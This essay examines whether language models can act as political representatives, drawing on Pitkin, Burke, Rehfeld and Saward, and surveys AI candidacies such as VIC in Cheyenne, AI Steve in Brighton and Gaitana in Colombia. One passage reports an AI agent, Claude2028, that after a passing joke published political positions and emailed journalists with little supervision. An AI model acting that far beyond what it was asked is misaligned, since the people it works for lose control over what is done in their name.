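# Language models as political representatives of voters

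## What political representation requires and how a language model works

In 2024 Victor Miller ran for mayor of Cheyenne, Wyoming, and told voters that he would govern through VIC, a chatbot he had built on OpenAI's GPT-4 (Thier, 2024, *The rise and fall of America's AI mayoral candidate*). VIC would make every decision, and Miller would serve as, in his words, its "meat avatar" (Cowboy State Daily, 2024, *Meet VIC, Wyoming's First AI Candidate Running For Cheyenne Mayor*).

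A language model is a program trained on large amounts of text to produce text in reply to text; a chatbot is a language model set up for conversation. Since 2017, several campaigns have offered voters a chatbot as their representative, and researchers have begun to build AI agents that would speak or vote for individual citizens. Whether a model should ever do this work depends partly on how good the models are, and they are improving fast. It also depends on what representation involves. Two people who agree about what a model can do may still disagree about whether it could represent anyone, because they mean different things by "represent".

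### Pitkin's four senses

Most discussions start from *The Concept of Representation* (1967), by the political theorist Hanna Pitkin. Her simplest definition of representation is making someone who is absent present again. That leaves a lot open, so Pitkin examined how people use the word and identified formal, descriptive, symbolic and substantive representation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Representation* lists a separate question for each. A representative can do well on one and badly on the others. For example, a mayor who wins a fair election and then ignores the town still formally represents it.

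Representation in the formal sense consists of authorization and accountability. Authorization is the act, usually an election, by which voters give someone the right to act for them. Accountability is the representative's duty to explain decisions to voters afterwards, and the voters' power to punish or remove the representative for them. Neither includes a standard for how well the representative does the job.

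If the law allowed it, an election could authorize VIC to hold office much as it authorizes a person, but it would be harder to tell what the voters had authorized. An elected person remains the same person after the vote, whereas the company behind a chatbot can replace the model with a newer one, and whoever runs the chatbot can rewrite its instructions, without changing its name. For the vote to mean what an ordinary vote means, voters would have to know which model they were choosing, what instructions it would follow, and who could change either.

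Accountability is harder. The political scientist Jane Mansbridge distinguishes two meanings of the term: giving an account of what one did and why, and facing sanctions for doing it badly. A chatbot can give an account to every resident who asks, at any hour, which no mayor can do, though the account may not match what actually produced the decision. Sanctions fit a chatbot less well. Politicians want to stay in office, so the threat of losing the next election disciplines them long before polling day. Voters could remove a chatbot too, but nothing in VIC's set-up gave it a career to protect, so the prospect of defeat could only have influenced Miller.

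Mansbridge's alternative, the selection model, suits a language model better. Voters pick an agent who already has reasons to do what they want, and afterwards rely mainly on the agent's explanations, with sanctions in the background. Good representation then depends almost entirely on the initial choice. Before choosing a language model, voters would need good reason to expect it to do what they want in situations where nobody has tested it.

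Descriptive representation means resemblance. Mirabeau told the Estates of Provence in 1789 that a representative body should be to the nation what a scale map is to its land. A language model cannot resemble the people of Cheyenne in the way many defenders of this idea have in mind, because it has never grown up or rented a home there, or belonged to a group that others kept out of office. But it might give the answers residents would give, in the same proportions. According to Programmable Mutter's *The AI democracy debate is weirdly narrow*, an essay that uses Pitkin's work to examine current proposals, engineers tend to like this version of representation because much of their work is making small, imperfect, usable copies of large things.

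Pitkin objected that a copy only supplies information. This kind of representing "entails neither authorization nor accountability", she wrote, and it has no room for leadership or new ideas. A perfect statistical portrait of Cheyenne would be an excellent opinion poll, but somebody would still have to run the city. Interests that people have not yet put into words are a second difficulty. Mansbridge thinks this is one of the situations in which shared background matters most, because a representative who has lived the same life can work out what something new will mean for people like them. A model learns from words, so it presumably has least to go on here.

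A flag or a monarch can represent a country in the symbolic sense, as long as the people represented accept the symbol as standing for them. A model would need no abilities to represent people in this way, but developers cannot build acceptance into a product. If half of a town finds a machine in the mayor's office insulting, the machine does not symbolically represent that half, even if it makes good decisions about road repairs.

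Pitkin preferred the substantive sense, which she defined as "acting in the interest of the represented, in a manner responsive to them". Both parts of this definition cause problems. "Interest" can mean what people want or what is good for them, regardless of what they want. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that theorists have never agreed on a measurable account of what is good for people, so many political scientists study expressed preferences instead. Builders of AI representatives are tempted to do the same, because surveys collect preferences.

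For Pitkin, a "responsive" representative can sometimes go against the voters' wishes, but no serious conflict between them should persist. The voters must remain people capable of judgement, whose wishes could always become relevant, while the representative must really act, with some independence. The voters therefore have to be both present and absent, which Pitkin called a paradox and recommended keeping. A model would have to work out where people's interests lie and act on them, then change course or give reasons when people object. One could doubt that a chatbot "acts" in Pitkin's sense; perhaps whoever configured it is the one acting, and the chatbot is the instrument. Either way, her requirement means in practice that there must be a way to detect when the model's decisions conflict with the voters' wishes, and that someone must be able to respond.

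### Burke at Bristol: delegates and trustees

An older and more practical form of Pitkin's paradox is the question of whether a representative should act as a delegate or a trustee. A delegate does what constituents say they want, while a trustee uses their own judgement about what is good for constituents. If most residents want a tax cut that will empty the city's pension fund in ten years, the delegate votes for it, and the trustee votes against it and explains why.

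Edmund Burke made the case for representatives acting as trustees in his *Speech to the Electors of Bristol* on 3 November 1774, after winning one of the city's two seats in Parliament. Henry Cruger, who won the other seat, had just spoken in favour of binding members to vote as their constituents instructed. Burke agreed that a member should give great weight to voters' wishes and put their interest before his own, but he would not give up his judgement to them: "Your Representative owes you, not his industry only, but his judgement".

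Burke had several reasons, and they apply to machines in different ways. He held that government is a matter of reason, though he conceded that if it were a matter of will, the voters' will should prevail. Under binding instructions, he argued, "the determination precedes the discussion", because voters perhaps three hundred miles away have decided before their representatives hear the arguments. He also saw Parliament as one assembly for one nation, not a congress of ambassadors from hostile interests, so a member had to consider the good of the whole. The passage on Burke in Great Thinkers' *The Concept of Representation* helps to explain his confidence in a member's judgment. Burke thought of interests, such as a mercantile or an agricultural interest, as objective things that exist apart from particular merchants and farmers. If he was right, a careful member in London can find out what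 an interest requires, and voters in Bristol may be mistaken about it.

Burke acted on this view, notably over trade with Ireland, and Bristol disliked it so much that he saw he could not win there in 1780. He withdrew from the poll and took a safe seat from a patron. The editor of the speech thinks he may well have been right on the issues and his constituents wrong. Either way, Bristol's voters could hold him to account, and he lost the seat because he had followed his own judgement.

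Theorists usually put James Madison on the delegate side. He described representative government as delegating power to a small number of citizens elected by the rest, and he warned that "enlightened statesmen will not always be at the helm". His remedy was a large and varied population. Its representatives respond to many different preferences, which partly protects everyone against any one faction, so the system does not depend on each representative being wise.

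*From Delegates to Trustees* (2025), a study of language models in both roles, points out that designers of AI representatives now have to choose between them. The choice is mostly a matter of character and conviction for a politician, but closer to a setting for a model. The person who configures the model can write "vote as most residents say they want" or "vote for what will serve residents best over twenty years", and get different behaviour from the same program. This gives voters a new concern about who writes the instructions.

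Burke objected that voters could be three hundred miles from the debate, and that distance no longer matters. But a program that votes from a record of its owner's past opinions still decides before the discussion, which was another of his complaints. A legislature of such programs, each pressing one person's preferences, would look much like his congress of ambassadors, unless they were designed to be able to change position in response to a good argument. They would then begin to act like trustees, and might vote for something their owners have never considered.

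The political theorist Andrew Rehfeld thinks that the labels "trustee" and "delegate" combine three separate questions: whether a lawmaker aims at the good of everyone or of a part, whose judgement the lawmaker relies on, and how far the lawmaker responds to the prospect of punishment. Burke's trustee aims at the good of everyone, uses his own judgement and accepts losing his seat. A language model can combine the three in ways that a human politician has little reason to. It could aim at one voter's good, rely on judgement instilled by its developer's training, and not respond to the prospect of punishment at all. Calling such a model a delegate because it serves one voter would hide the source of its judgement and its indifference to punishment.

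### Representation as something an audience grants

Rehfeld has also proposed a much less demanding account, in which someone is a representative if the relevant audience accepts them as one. An ambassador from a dictatorship represents that country at the United Nations because the other governments treat the ambassador as its representative, even though the citizens had no choice. On this account, a language model becomes a representative when the relevant audience accepts it as one, even if it does the job terribly.

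The people whose recognition makes someone a representative need not be the voters. For a mayor, they include the officials who print the ballot, who apply rules about who qualifies. Laramie County's *Cheyenne mayoral candidate Victor Miller* (2024) announced that Miller was the candidate and the chatbot VIC was not. Outside formal office, there may be no such rules. The philosopher Wendy Salkin describes informal representatives, who gain their standing because an audience treats them as a credible source on what a group wants, sometimes without the representatives knowing it. A city official who regularly asked a chatbot what renters think about parking would give it something like that status without any renter having voted on it.

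Michael Saward looked at the same process from the side of the person seeking acceptance. In *The Representative Claim*, Saward (2006) argued that representation is a claim that someone makes and an audience accepts or rejects. In his five-part formula, a maker puts forward a subject, which stands for an object, which relates to a referent, and offers all this to an audience. In Cheyenne, the maker was Miller and the subject was VIC. The object was a particular picture of the residents, something like "people whose city officials cannot apply their own rules" (Miller got the idea after the city refused his request for public records). The referent was the actual residents, and the audience was the electorate.

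Saward was concerned with the gap between the object, a representative's portrayal of the people represented, and the referent, the people themselves. He criticised Pitkin for taking the represented as given, as though their interests were already there for a representative to find. The delegate and trustee models rest on the same assumption. In practice, a politician offers people a necessarily partial portrayal of themselves and hopes they will recognise it, but an audience can always dispute it. In the 2005 British election, the Conservative leader Michael Howard portrayed voters as deeply worried about immigration, and on Saward's reading of the result, many of them did not accept the portrayal.

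If Saward is right, a model of a voter is also a portrait, and somebody decided what to put in it. The builders of such models tend to talk instead about capturing preferences, as if a preference were a fact about a person, like a blood type. A voter needs the portrait to be accurate, but also needs to be able to see it and reject it. Saward warned that claims can silence the people they describe, and that minorities with privileged access to the technology of making claims can use them as weapons.

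His approach has a well-known weakness. If representatives help to create what people want, then being responsive to those wants seems to lose its moral point, and critics have called the approach a normative dead end. A chatbot that spends months talking politics with someone may change that person's opinions and then accurately report the new ones. The political theorist Lisa Disch replies to the critics by examining the conditions under which people formed their preferences, including who had the chance to make claims and who could respond. Those conditions seem the right thing to examine for chatbots too.

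### How a language model gets its behaviour

A voter would mostly need to know where a model's answers come from. There are three main sources, and different people control them.

The first is training on text. A developer collects an enormous amount of writing and has the program predict which word or piece of a word comes next. Given "The council voted to raise the", the program assigns a probability to every possible continuation, some to "minimum", some to "rent", and almost none to "because". The training procedure compares the prediction with what the writer wrote and adjusts the program's billions of internal numbers so that the real continuation becomes a little more probable next time. To reply to a question, the finished model picks a likely next piece, adds it to the text, and repeats. The choice is usually partly random, so the same question can get different answers.

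The training text includes union leaflets, chamber of commerce newsletters, sermons and party manifestos. To predict all of them well, a model has to learn the patterns of each, so training does not reward having a single political outlook. The patterns it reproduces depend on the preceding text. This is the basic reason one model can express opposed views.

A model at that stage continues text and is not much use as an assistant, so the developer fine-tunes it, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples to change how it behaves. The examples may be answers to imitate, or pairs of answers with a rating of which is better. Much of a chatbot's default behavior comes from fine-tuning, including how it responds to a question about abortion or taxes when nobody has told it whose side to take. Fine-tuning changes the model itself, and users cannot see the examples.

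The system prompt comes third. It is a set of standing instructions that whoever runs the chatbot supplies before any user speaks. It doesn't change the model itself, only the text the model continues from, but it has a large effect on the answers. A prompt describing a retired rancher who wants lower property taxes and distrusts the state government will produce answers that lean differently from those for a nurse who rents and wants more buses. The operator can also add documents. Miller seems to have relied mostly on this kind of light customization for VIC. The Washington Examiner's *Wyoming mayoral candidate campaigns on having AI run the city* (2024) reports that he made a bot from ChatGPT and gave it the city's ordinances and other papers.

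Researchers have also fine-tuned models specifically to represent people. *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making* (2025) defines representation almost as Pitkin did, as making an absent person's preferences present, in this case through a proxy that takes part in the process. The experiment concerned groups of people with differing views who try to reach a consensus statement in ordinary language, and it found that fine-tuning models to stand in for individual members was feasible. Each model had to be faithful to one particular person while responding to what others in the group put forward. This is a stricter target than most simulations of human behaviour use, because a model could not meet it just by sounding like people in general or by matching the group on average.

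Whichever method the builder uses, the instructions won't cover every question. The rancher's prompt, for example, doesn't mention library opening hours. If asked to vote on them, the model will still answer, drawing on patterns in the training text about people like ranchers and on whatever defaults the developer's fine-tuning left. That answer will look just like one based on something the rancher said. Rehfeld asks whose judgement a representative relies on. A model relies on a mix of judgements from the voter, the operator, the developer and the many people who wrote its training text, in proportions that change from one question to the next.

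### Three arrangements

Proposals for putting such a program to political use come in three forms, and arguments that work against one often miss the others.

An AI office-holder is a model that itself makes the decisions of an elected office, regardless of whose name is on the ballot. One model serves the whole constituency, so it has to settle conflicts among voters, such as those between drivers and cyclists, and someone must have instructed or trained it in how to do so.

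A digital twin is a model set up to predict one voter's political choices and, in some proposals, to act on them. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Be Your Personal Political Proxy* (2025), an excerpt from a book on AI and government, describes a proxy that follows every issue on the ballot and votes on its owner's behalf in real time. Its premise is that representative democracy exists because not everyone can be in the room for every decision. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) adds that twins could express preferences issue by issue, whereas elections make people choose between bundles of policies. It extends the idea to political parties, whose positions are scattered across speeches, votes and documents. The difficulty there is building a collective position without erasing the disagreements inside the party. Even with twins, somebody still has to write the proposals they vote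 on and choose the rule for combining their preferences.

Predicting and acting, the two parts of that definition, differ more than they seem to. *Constructivism and the Logic of Political Representation* (Fossen, 2019) distinguishes two senses of representation, portraying something as something and acting for someone. A twin that only predicts portrays its owner, who can inspect and correct the portrayal, and a bad one does little harm. Once the twin casts votes, it acts for the owner, and every requirement of authorization and accountability applies to it, even for votes the owner never looks at.

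In the third arrangement, a human holds the office and uses a model or obeys one. This ranges from a councillor who has a chatbot summarise a budget to a human proxy, who holds the office in law but has promised to do what a model or platform decides. Miller offered to be a human proxy, which would have made VIC an AI office-holder in everything except law. The councillor differs from the proxy in being free, and sometimes willing, to decide against the model. This difference is hard to see from outside, because a councillor who has followed the chatbot's recommendation forty times in a row may have judged it right each time or may have stopped reading the papers.

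## The AI candidates so far and how voters responded

For every AI candidate that has reached a ballot so far, a human would have taken the seat. No election authority in the campaigns below accepted a machine as the candidate. When journalists reported that a robot or a chatbot was "on the ballot", the ballot usually listed a human, and sometimes the campaign had no candidate on it.

None of the six best-known campaigns won. The most successful, in Japan in 2018, took about 9% of the vote.

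| Campaign | Who built it | Who stood in law | Software | How it was to decide | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAM, New Zealand, 2017 | Nick Gerritsen, Walter Langelaar and the firm Touch Tech | Nobody | Chatbot linked to social media | By collecting voters' views | Never stood |
| Michihito Matsuda, Tama, Japan, 2018 | Matsuda | Matsuda | Unspecified AI, with a humanoid robot as its public face | AI would evaluate residents' requests | About 4,000 votes (9%), third of three |
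| Leader Lars and the Synthetic Party, Denmark, 2022 | Artist collective Computer Lars | Nobody | Chatbot drawing on texts by Danish fringe parties | Chatbot would lead the party and supply its programme | Did not qualify for the ballot |
| AI Steve, Brighton Pavilion, UK, 2024 | Steve Endacott's company Neural Voice | Endacott, listed as "AI, Steve" | Neural Voice's voice chatbot | Chatbot gathers ideas, volunteers approve them, Endacott votes accordingly | 179 of 52,363 votes (0.3%), last of eight |
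| VIC, Cheyenne, US, 2024 | Victor Miller | Miller, under his own name | Customised chatbot on OpenAI's GPT-4 | VIC decides, Miller carries it out | 327 of 11,036 votes (3%), fourth of six |
| Gaitana IA, Colombia, 2026 | Carlos Redondo and other members of the Zenú community | Carlos Redondo Rincón and Luz Rincón, listed as "IA" | Its makers' accounts conflict | Majority, consensus or at least 100 approvals, depending on the account | Under 3,000 votes, less than 2% of those for the Indigenous seat |

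### The early campaigns

SAM, often called the first virtual politician, came from a small group in Wellington. Nick Gerritsen spoke for it, Walter Langelaar of Victoria University of Wellington ran the research, and the software company Touch Tech helped build the platform. They planned to run SAM in the 2020 general election, but SAM did not run. In 2023 the project changed its name to Parker Politics.

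In December 2017, newspapers reported that supporters had nominated Alisa, the voice assistant made by the Russian technology company Yandex, to run against Vladimir Putin. The March 2018 ballot listed eight candidates, all of them people, so some later accounts, which say Alisa lost but took a large share of the vote, can't be right.

Michihito Matsuda ran for mayor of Tama, a city in western Tokyo, with a humanoid robot as the face of his campaign, so the story that a robot ran for mayor is half true. He said that AI would listen to residents' requests and evaluate them. He won 9% of the vote, which is still the highest share for any of the six AI candidates, though voters tired of the incumbent had few alternatives in a three-way race.

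Matsuda's cause then became a small local party, the AI Party, which says it entrusts all its policy-making to AI. It has lost most of its contests. In 2024 a candidate called "AI Mayor" came 17th of 56 for governor of Tokyo. But in March that year one of the party's nominees, Tsukasa Yuji, won a seat on the town assembly of Kosaka, in northern Japan. This appears to be the only win for any organisation of this kind. Because the winner was a human candidate in a small-town election, it's hard to tell how much the AI contributed.

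The Synthetic Party in Denmark was partly a work of art. The collective Computer Lars, led by the philosopher and artist Asker Bryld Staunæs, produced a party programme and a chatbot leader, Leader Lars, from texts that Danish fringe parties had published since 1970. The programme included a universal basic income, and some of its policies contradicted each other. The party wanted to represent the roughly 20% of Danes who do not vote. In Saward's terms, the audience for this representative claim was people who had already decided not to vote. The party fell far short of the roughly 20,000 signatures that a new Danish party needs, so Danes could not vote for it.

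### AI Steve in Brighton

By 2024 anyone could rent a language model that could hold a decent conversation, and candidates began to build campaigns around these models. Steve Endacott, a 59-year-old businessman, stood for the British Parliament as an independent in Brighton Pavilion. His company, Neural Voice, makes voice chatbots. Popular Science's *AI candidates are running for office* describes his plan for a chatbot called AI Steve to talk to as many as 10,000 people at once, then transcribe and summarise the conversations. Endacott would use the summaries to decide which policies to push.

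Volunteers would act as a check between the chatbot and Parliament. "Creators" would turn ideas into policies, and "validators" would spend a few minutes a week vetting them to "stop daft policies", according to the campaign website, as quoted by Euronews (2024). Endacott wanted 500 validators and argued that nobody could easily hack them, according to Fox News' *UK parliamentary candidate runs as 'first AI lawmaker' with interactive AI avatar*. He also promised to vote as the process directed even when he disagreed.

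On paper, AI Steve was hardly an AI office-holder, because the validators made the final decisions on policy and the language model only recorded and summarized constituents' views. But summarizing the views of a whole constituency carries considerable power. If 3,000 people complain about parking in 3,000 different ways, whatever condenses their complaints into one proposal has already made most of the choices before a validator sees it.

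The campaign also had a full set of policies. In *Election Q&A with Steve AI* (2024), Booker-Lewis printed the candidate's answers to voters' questions, which included taking the water companies back into public ownership, raising national insurance (a payroll tax) from 8% to 12%, and an immediate ceasefire in Gaza. The candidate's statement on Democracy Club's *AI Steve* (2024) credits Endacott with many of the initial ideas. According to the statement, he needed a chatbot because he kept a house in Brighton but now lived in Rochdale, some 200 miles away, which limited his time for talking to constituents. This may have worried voters who care about descriptive representation.

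One reader who commented under the interview thought Endacott had misunderstood the job, pointing out that backbench MPs spend their time on casework and voting and hardly ever get to invent a policy. The reader thought the software might suit the casework better.

AI Steve is the closest case so far to an AI being on the ballot. The official record, UK Parliament's *Election for the constituency of Brighton Pavilion on 4 July 2024*, lists the candidate's surname as "AI" and first name as "Steve". But The Conversation noted before the vote that Endacott would sit in Parliament if AI Steve won. AI Steve received 179 votes, fewer than the 257 for Citizen Skwith of the Official Monster Raving Loony Party, a long-running joke party. The campaign also lost its deposit because its vote share was below 5%.

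Endacott had run for office once before, under his own name. In 2022 he stood as a Conservative in one ward of Rochdale council and came last there too, but with 487 votes, more than his avatar received from an electorate of almost 75,000. The two contests differ in too many ways for the gap to show how many votes the AI lost him. The most important difference is that in 2022 he had a major party's name next to his.

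### VIC in Cheyenne

Victor Miller's offer was simpler than Endacott's and went further, because nobody would be in charge of VIC's ideas as volunteers had been for Endacott's chatbot. Miller would feed VIC emails and meeting documents, and it would do "100% of the voting" on papers that he did not intend to read, as he put it in Straight Arrow's *AI-assisted mayoral candidate in Wyoming sparks legal questions*. He doubted that the current officials read them either. Residents and reporters could ask VIC questions, and Miller would print out the replies. Fox Business' *Wyoming mayoral candidate promises to let OpenAI bot govern capital city* reports that he would still shake hands and attend ribbon-cuttings, while VIC decided whether to sign or veto legislation.

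Cheyenne's city clerk, Kristina Jones, certified Miller as a candidate in May 2024. On 10 June Wyoming's secretary of state, Chuck Gray, urged Jones to reject him. Gray argued that state law lets only a "qualified elector" run, that a qualified elector has to be a real person, and that the application broke the letter and the spirit of the election code. Miller replied that he was the one running. Jones agreed that the human was still the candidate, even if he had chosen to take direction from a bot.

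Gray's objection was sound, but it did not apply to Miller's proposal. A rule about who may be a candidate can keep a chatbot off the ballot, but it offers no obvious way to stop a lawfully elected mayor from always following a chatbot's instructions.

The remaining dispute was over Miller's name on the ballot. Miller said that he had not entered the acronym VIC on his application, and that "Vic" is short for Victor. Wyoming may allow candidates to appear on the ballot under the name by which they are generally known. On 5 July the county clerk, Debra Lee, ruled that Miller was not generally known as VIC. In her reasons, which the radio station KGAB published, she pointed out that he had repeatedly described himself in interviews as the "meat avatar" and VIC as something separate. She concluded that printing VIC's name would confuse voters about whom they were electing.

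Laramie County stated that the application, which Miller filed in person, listed the name Victor Miller. This contradicts Thier's account that VIC's name was originally on the ballot in place of Miller's. Miller's claim after the vote that he was the first person to put AI "directly on the ballot" is wrong for the same reason.

OpenAI caused Miller more trouble than the state did. On 18 June the company cut off his access to the tool behind VIC. A spokesperson said it had acted over uses "violating our policies against political campaigning", according to Live Science's *OpenAI shuts down AI agent that was 'running for mayor' in Wyoming*. OpenAI shut down tools for two AI candidates, according to a CNN report that George Washington University's Institute for Data, Democracy & Politics reposted as *Mayor AI?*. Miller had said he would switch to Llama 3, a Meta model that anyone can download,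 if OpenAI cut him off. Instead, he built VIC 2.0 on the same OpenAI service, where it worked as before.

The ban did little to stop the campaign, but it showed that OpenAI could switch VIC off. If Miller had been mayor in June, OpenAI could have removed the city's decision-maker, and the city would have had to wait for Miller to rebuild it. OpenAI's stated reason for the ban concerned campaigning, which ends on election day, but the company could still close an account after that.

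The company could change VIC without intending to. In the middle of the campaign, an update changed VIC's voice from a masculine cowboy's to a cheerful woman's, and soon afterwards the chatbot began to mispronounce its own name, according to InsideHook's *An AI Chatbot Is Running for Mayor*. The new voice was a trivial change that everyone could hear, but an update that shifted how VIC weighed a tax cut against a bus route would have been much harder to notice.

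Miller acknowledged that voters had little to go on. Popular Science reports that he said, "Obviously, if you're voting for VIC, you're voting for Victor Miller," and asked people to trust him to let the chatbot do the work, though nothing would have bound him to that promise. When asked about VIC's politics, he told Thier that it was a mainstream OpenAI model and was probably pragmatic, centrist and slightly left-leaning.

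In the 20 August primary, which sent the top two candidates on to November, Miller came fourth of six, as GZERO Media's *The AI who lost an election* records. The incumbent, Patrick Collins, took 6,286 votes, or 57%. Miller found his 327 votes encouraging because he has few friends and relatives in the city, so he reasoned that most must have come from strangers. He has a point, since 3% shows some support for an unknown candidate who promised not to do the job himself, and it is almost nine times AI Steve's share.

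Gray concluded that the AI message "did not resonate with voters". David Karpf, who studies media and politics at George Washington University, had already called AI candidacies a gimmick. He thought lawmakers had no need to legislate because nobody would vote for a chatbot to run a government. Miller later announced a Rational Governance Alliance, which would back future candidates willing to act as an AI's legal and physical go-betweens.

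### Gaitana in Colombia

Unlike the Brighton and Cheyenne campaigns, Gaitana IA had an existing community behind it. Carlos Redondo and other members of the Zenú, an Indigenous people on Colombia's Caribbean coast, created it. They named it after an Indigenous woman who led resistance in the sixteenth century, and gave it blue skin and a robotic voice. "IA" is the Spanish abbreviation for artificial intelligence. The campaign sought seats that Colombia reserves for Indigenous representatives in the elections of 8 March 2026, and presented Gaitana as an environmentalist and a defender of animal rights.

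Colombian law does not let a non-human register as a candidate, so two people registered instead. Carlos Redondo Rincón, a mechatronics engineer, ran for the Senate, and Luz Rincón, an Embera-Katío sociologist, ran for the House of Representatives (Acosta, 2026, *'Gaitana IA'*). Voters chose them by marking the letters "IA". Pulse's *Meet Gaitana, the Digital Candidate on Colombia's Ballot* reports that the election authorities called the candidacy legally registered and said the ballot would identify it as artificial intelligence. Colombia formally allowed roughly what Laramie County had refused, a ballot entry that names the software and leaves out the people. This made it more important for voters to know how those people would decide, but the makers' accounts conflict.

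Ynetnews' *AI enters politics* describes the process most fully. If a 200-page bill comes before Congress, Gaitana turns it into five infographics and sends them to a community of more than 10,000 Indigenous and Afro-Colombian people. They reply with their opinions, and the software sorts the replies into "yes" and "no" and counts them. Whichever side has more than 50% determines the vote, and the two humans then act on the result.

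After the election, the co-founder Natalia Aase gave Acosta a different account, describing Gaitana as "a consensus tool". She said community members aged 14 to 25 had developed it by digitising the way the Zenú already make decisions, with men, women and young people sitting around tables to discuss fishing or women's health. Once an initiative reached consensus, the people holding the seats would decide the direction of the proposed laws. Aase also said that at least 100 people had to approve a decision.

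These three rules distribute power differently. In a group of 10,000, majority rule lets 5,001 people bind the representative against the wishes of the other 4,999. Consensus lets a determined minority hold up a proposal, and a threshold of 100 lets one member in a hundred carry it. Accounts of the humans' role also differ. Ynetnews describes them as following Gaitana's directives, which would make them human proxies. Aase said "they are humans leading the project" and complained that the local media had wrongly written about an AI going to Congress.

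It is also unclear what kind of software Gaitana uses. Its makers have described it as built on DeepSeek, a Chinese language model, but Aase told Acosta that it was "not a generative AI" and was nothing like ChatGPT. By that account, it organised what users supplied and used a blockchain (a shared record that is hard to alter afterwards) for security. This is hard to reconcile with the infographics. Reducing 200 pages to five pictures requires deciding what to leave out, and sorting thousands of free-form opinions into "yes" and "no" requires deciding how to count hesitant answers. A language model can do both, and if one did, it had real influence over the outcome without casting a vote, much as AI Steve's summaries would have had.

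Lozada and Chandran, in *An AI avatar is running to represent Indigenous voters in Colombia*, noted concerns about bias and about access. A platform hears only from people who have a phone, a signal and some free time, while a table in the village can include those who don't. Aase argued that the threshold reduced the risk of manipulation, because someone might sway one person but could not sway a hundred without knowing who they were. That works against bribery but less well against fake accounts, because anonymity also makes it harder to check that the hundred are real people, and a blockchain preserves fake approvals as well as real ones. The whole system ran on three small servers, and Redondo acknowledged, in NDTV's *Meet Gaitana, Blue-Coloured AI Bot Running For A Seat In Colombian Parliament*, that data security and the combining of diverse opinions both needed work.

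Gaitana received fewer than 3,000 votes, less than 2% of those cast for the Indigenous seat. Acosta takes this as a sign that many people remain sceptical of the approach. If the platform really had more than 10,000 members, as its own figures indicate, at least seven in ten did not vote for the candidate that promised to do what they said. Some may have been too young to vote, given the age of the developers. Others may have signed up only out of curiosity.

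### Candidates in name only

Other projects have presented a chatbot as a candidate without asking anyone to vote for it. In 2024 Belarus's exiled opposition leader, Sviatlana Tsikhanouskaya, presented Yas Gaspadar, a chatbot built on GPT-4, as a parliamentary candidate. She was protesting against elections that real opponents of the government cannot safely enter, and she pointed out that this candidate could not be arrested. In April 2026 Clark Dean, a Republican running for governor of Georgia, launched the "Dean Machine", a campaign chatbot that explains his programme as a version of himself, according to BriefGlance's *Georgia's 'Dean Machine'* (2026).

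Claude2028 is a mock campaign for the American presidency by an AI agent, a model that can take actions such as sending emails and publishing web pages without a person approving each one. It had the least human supervision of any candidate described here. The campaign began when Jenny Nicholson, a former advertising creative, joked in passing to Anthropic's Claude about a "Claude for President" sticker. Within an hour the agent had drafted campaign principles and built a website. It went on to publish positions on abortion and gun control and to email journalists, including Muir, who wrote *The AI candidate running for the White House*. Muir asked Nicholson how independent the agent was. It chose which questions to answer, but Nicholson had set it up with instructions that reflected her own broadly liberal principles, and Muir found those principles throughout the platform.

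### What people tell pollsters

AI candidates have received very few votes, but surveys suggest much wider support for AI representatives. IE University in Spain has surveyed Europeans about technology and politics since 2019. In its first survey, of about 2,500 adults, a quarter were somewhat or totally in favour of letting an AI make important decisions about the running of their country. In 2021, it asked 2,769 people in 11 countries about giving some of the seats in their national parliament to an AI with access to their data, and 51% of the Europeans were in favour.

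Support did not necessarily double in two years, because the question changed. The 2019 question was about an AI running things. The 2021 question combined an AI with a cut in the number of politicians, which is popular by itself in many countries. Someone with a low opinion of parliament could say yes without having any view on AI. The 2021 proposal also kept most of the human members, which is a smaller step than giving an AI a mayor's office.

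Answers varied widely by country. Support was highest in China, at 75%. In Spain 66% were in favour, while 69% in Britain and 60% in the United States were against. With an average of about 250 people per country, each figure could be off by about six points, but the gap between Spain and Britain is far too big to be due to chance.

Even the British figure is hard to reconcile with AI Steve's result in Brighton Pavilion. If only a quarter of the people who voted there liked the idea of AI members of parliament, a somewhat low estimate based on the 2021 survey for Britain, that would be about 13,000 people. AI Steve got 179 votes, or roughly one for every seventy of them.

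Much of the gap between survey support and votes comes from how elections work. People answering a survey can accept any number of ideas, but voters filling a single seat can support only one candidate. A Green voter in Brighton who would be happy to see a few algorithms in Parliament could still vote for the Green candidate, who won by more than 14,000 votes. For an AI candidate to win, voters have to prefer it to every other candidate and think it has enough of a chance to be worth their vote, and many human independents meet neither condition.

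The survey's AI was also imaginary, so respondents could fill in the details themselves, and presumably many pictured something competent and impartial. Voters in Cheyenne were judging a particular chatbot. Its voice changed halfway through the campaign, and the man running it said he would not read the documents. A real AI candidate has an owner, a supplier and positions on specific issues such as water companies, and each of these gives some voters a reason to vote against it.

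Telling a pollster that a machine could do better than current politicians is an easy way to complain about them, and it has no consequences. The same irritation can lead people to vote for an AI candidate, and Miller and Redondo both campaigned on it, but in the polling booth people also consider that whoever they choose may have to govern. Other surveys show more caution about AI. Popular Science cites a poll by the University of Chicago and the Associated Press in which 58% of American adults worried that AI would spread misinformation before the 2024 election. A person could share that worry and still tell IE University that an algorithm should have a seat.

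The surveys still have some value, but the election results don't settle what voters think of the idea, because all of the candidates who reached a ballot were outsiders and most would have lost under any label. A fairer test would offer people two candidates with the same party and programme, one of whom promises to follow a named model, and would tell them who runs the model. The IE University questions don't include a rival candidate or name the model, and the elections so far haven't compared candidates from the same party.

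## The case for a language model in office

Promoters argue that an AI office-holder would govern well because it can hear every constituent, can read every bill in full, has no career or bribes to sway it, and applies the same standard to everyone. The election results do not show whether they are right. Each of the four claims concerns something that human politicians do badly, but each also depends on assumptions that the promoters seldom spelled out.

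### The promoters' four claims

Cheyenne has just under 65,000 residents. A mayor who gave each of them ten minutes would need more than five years of full-time work, longer than a mayor's term. A chatbot can hold all those conversations at once and keep a record of every one. SAM's standard introduction included the line "I will never forget or ignore what you tell me", and Victoria University of Wellington's *Meet the world’s first virtual politician* (2017) reported that it was receiving more than 2,000 messages a day early on. The software firm Springload, promoting SAM, said it could also take account of people too young to vote and people in prison. The argument is that if a representative takes in what everyone says, its decisions will reflect the whole town and not just the people who can get an appointment.

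For that to hold, people have to write in, their messages have to affect decisions, and everyone's messages have to count equally. SAM's design did not meet the last condition. Touchtech's *Sam*, a description by one of the firms that built it, called the chatbot "truly neutral" and promised equal treatment for every New Zealander. The technical overview then explained that the software would infer from users' comments how agreeable and open they were, and that this "affects the impact of their opinion on public policy". Voters' opinions might therefore have counted differently depending on their personalities.

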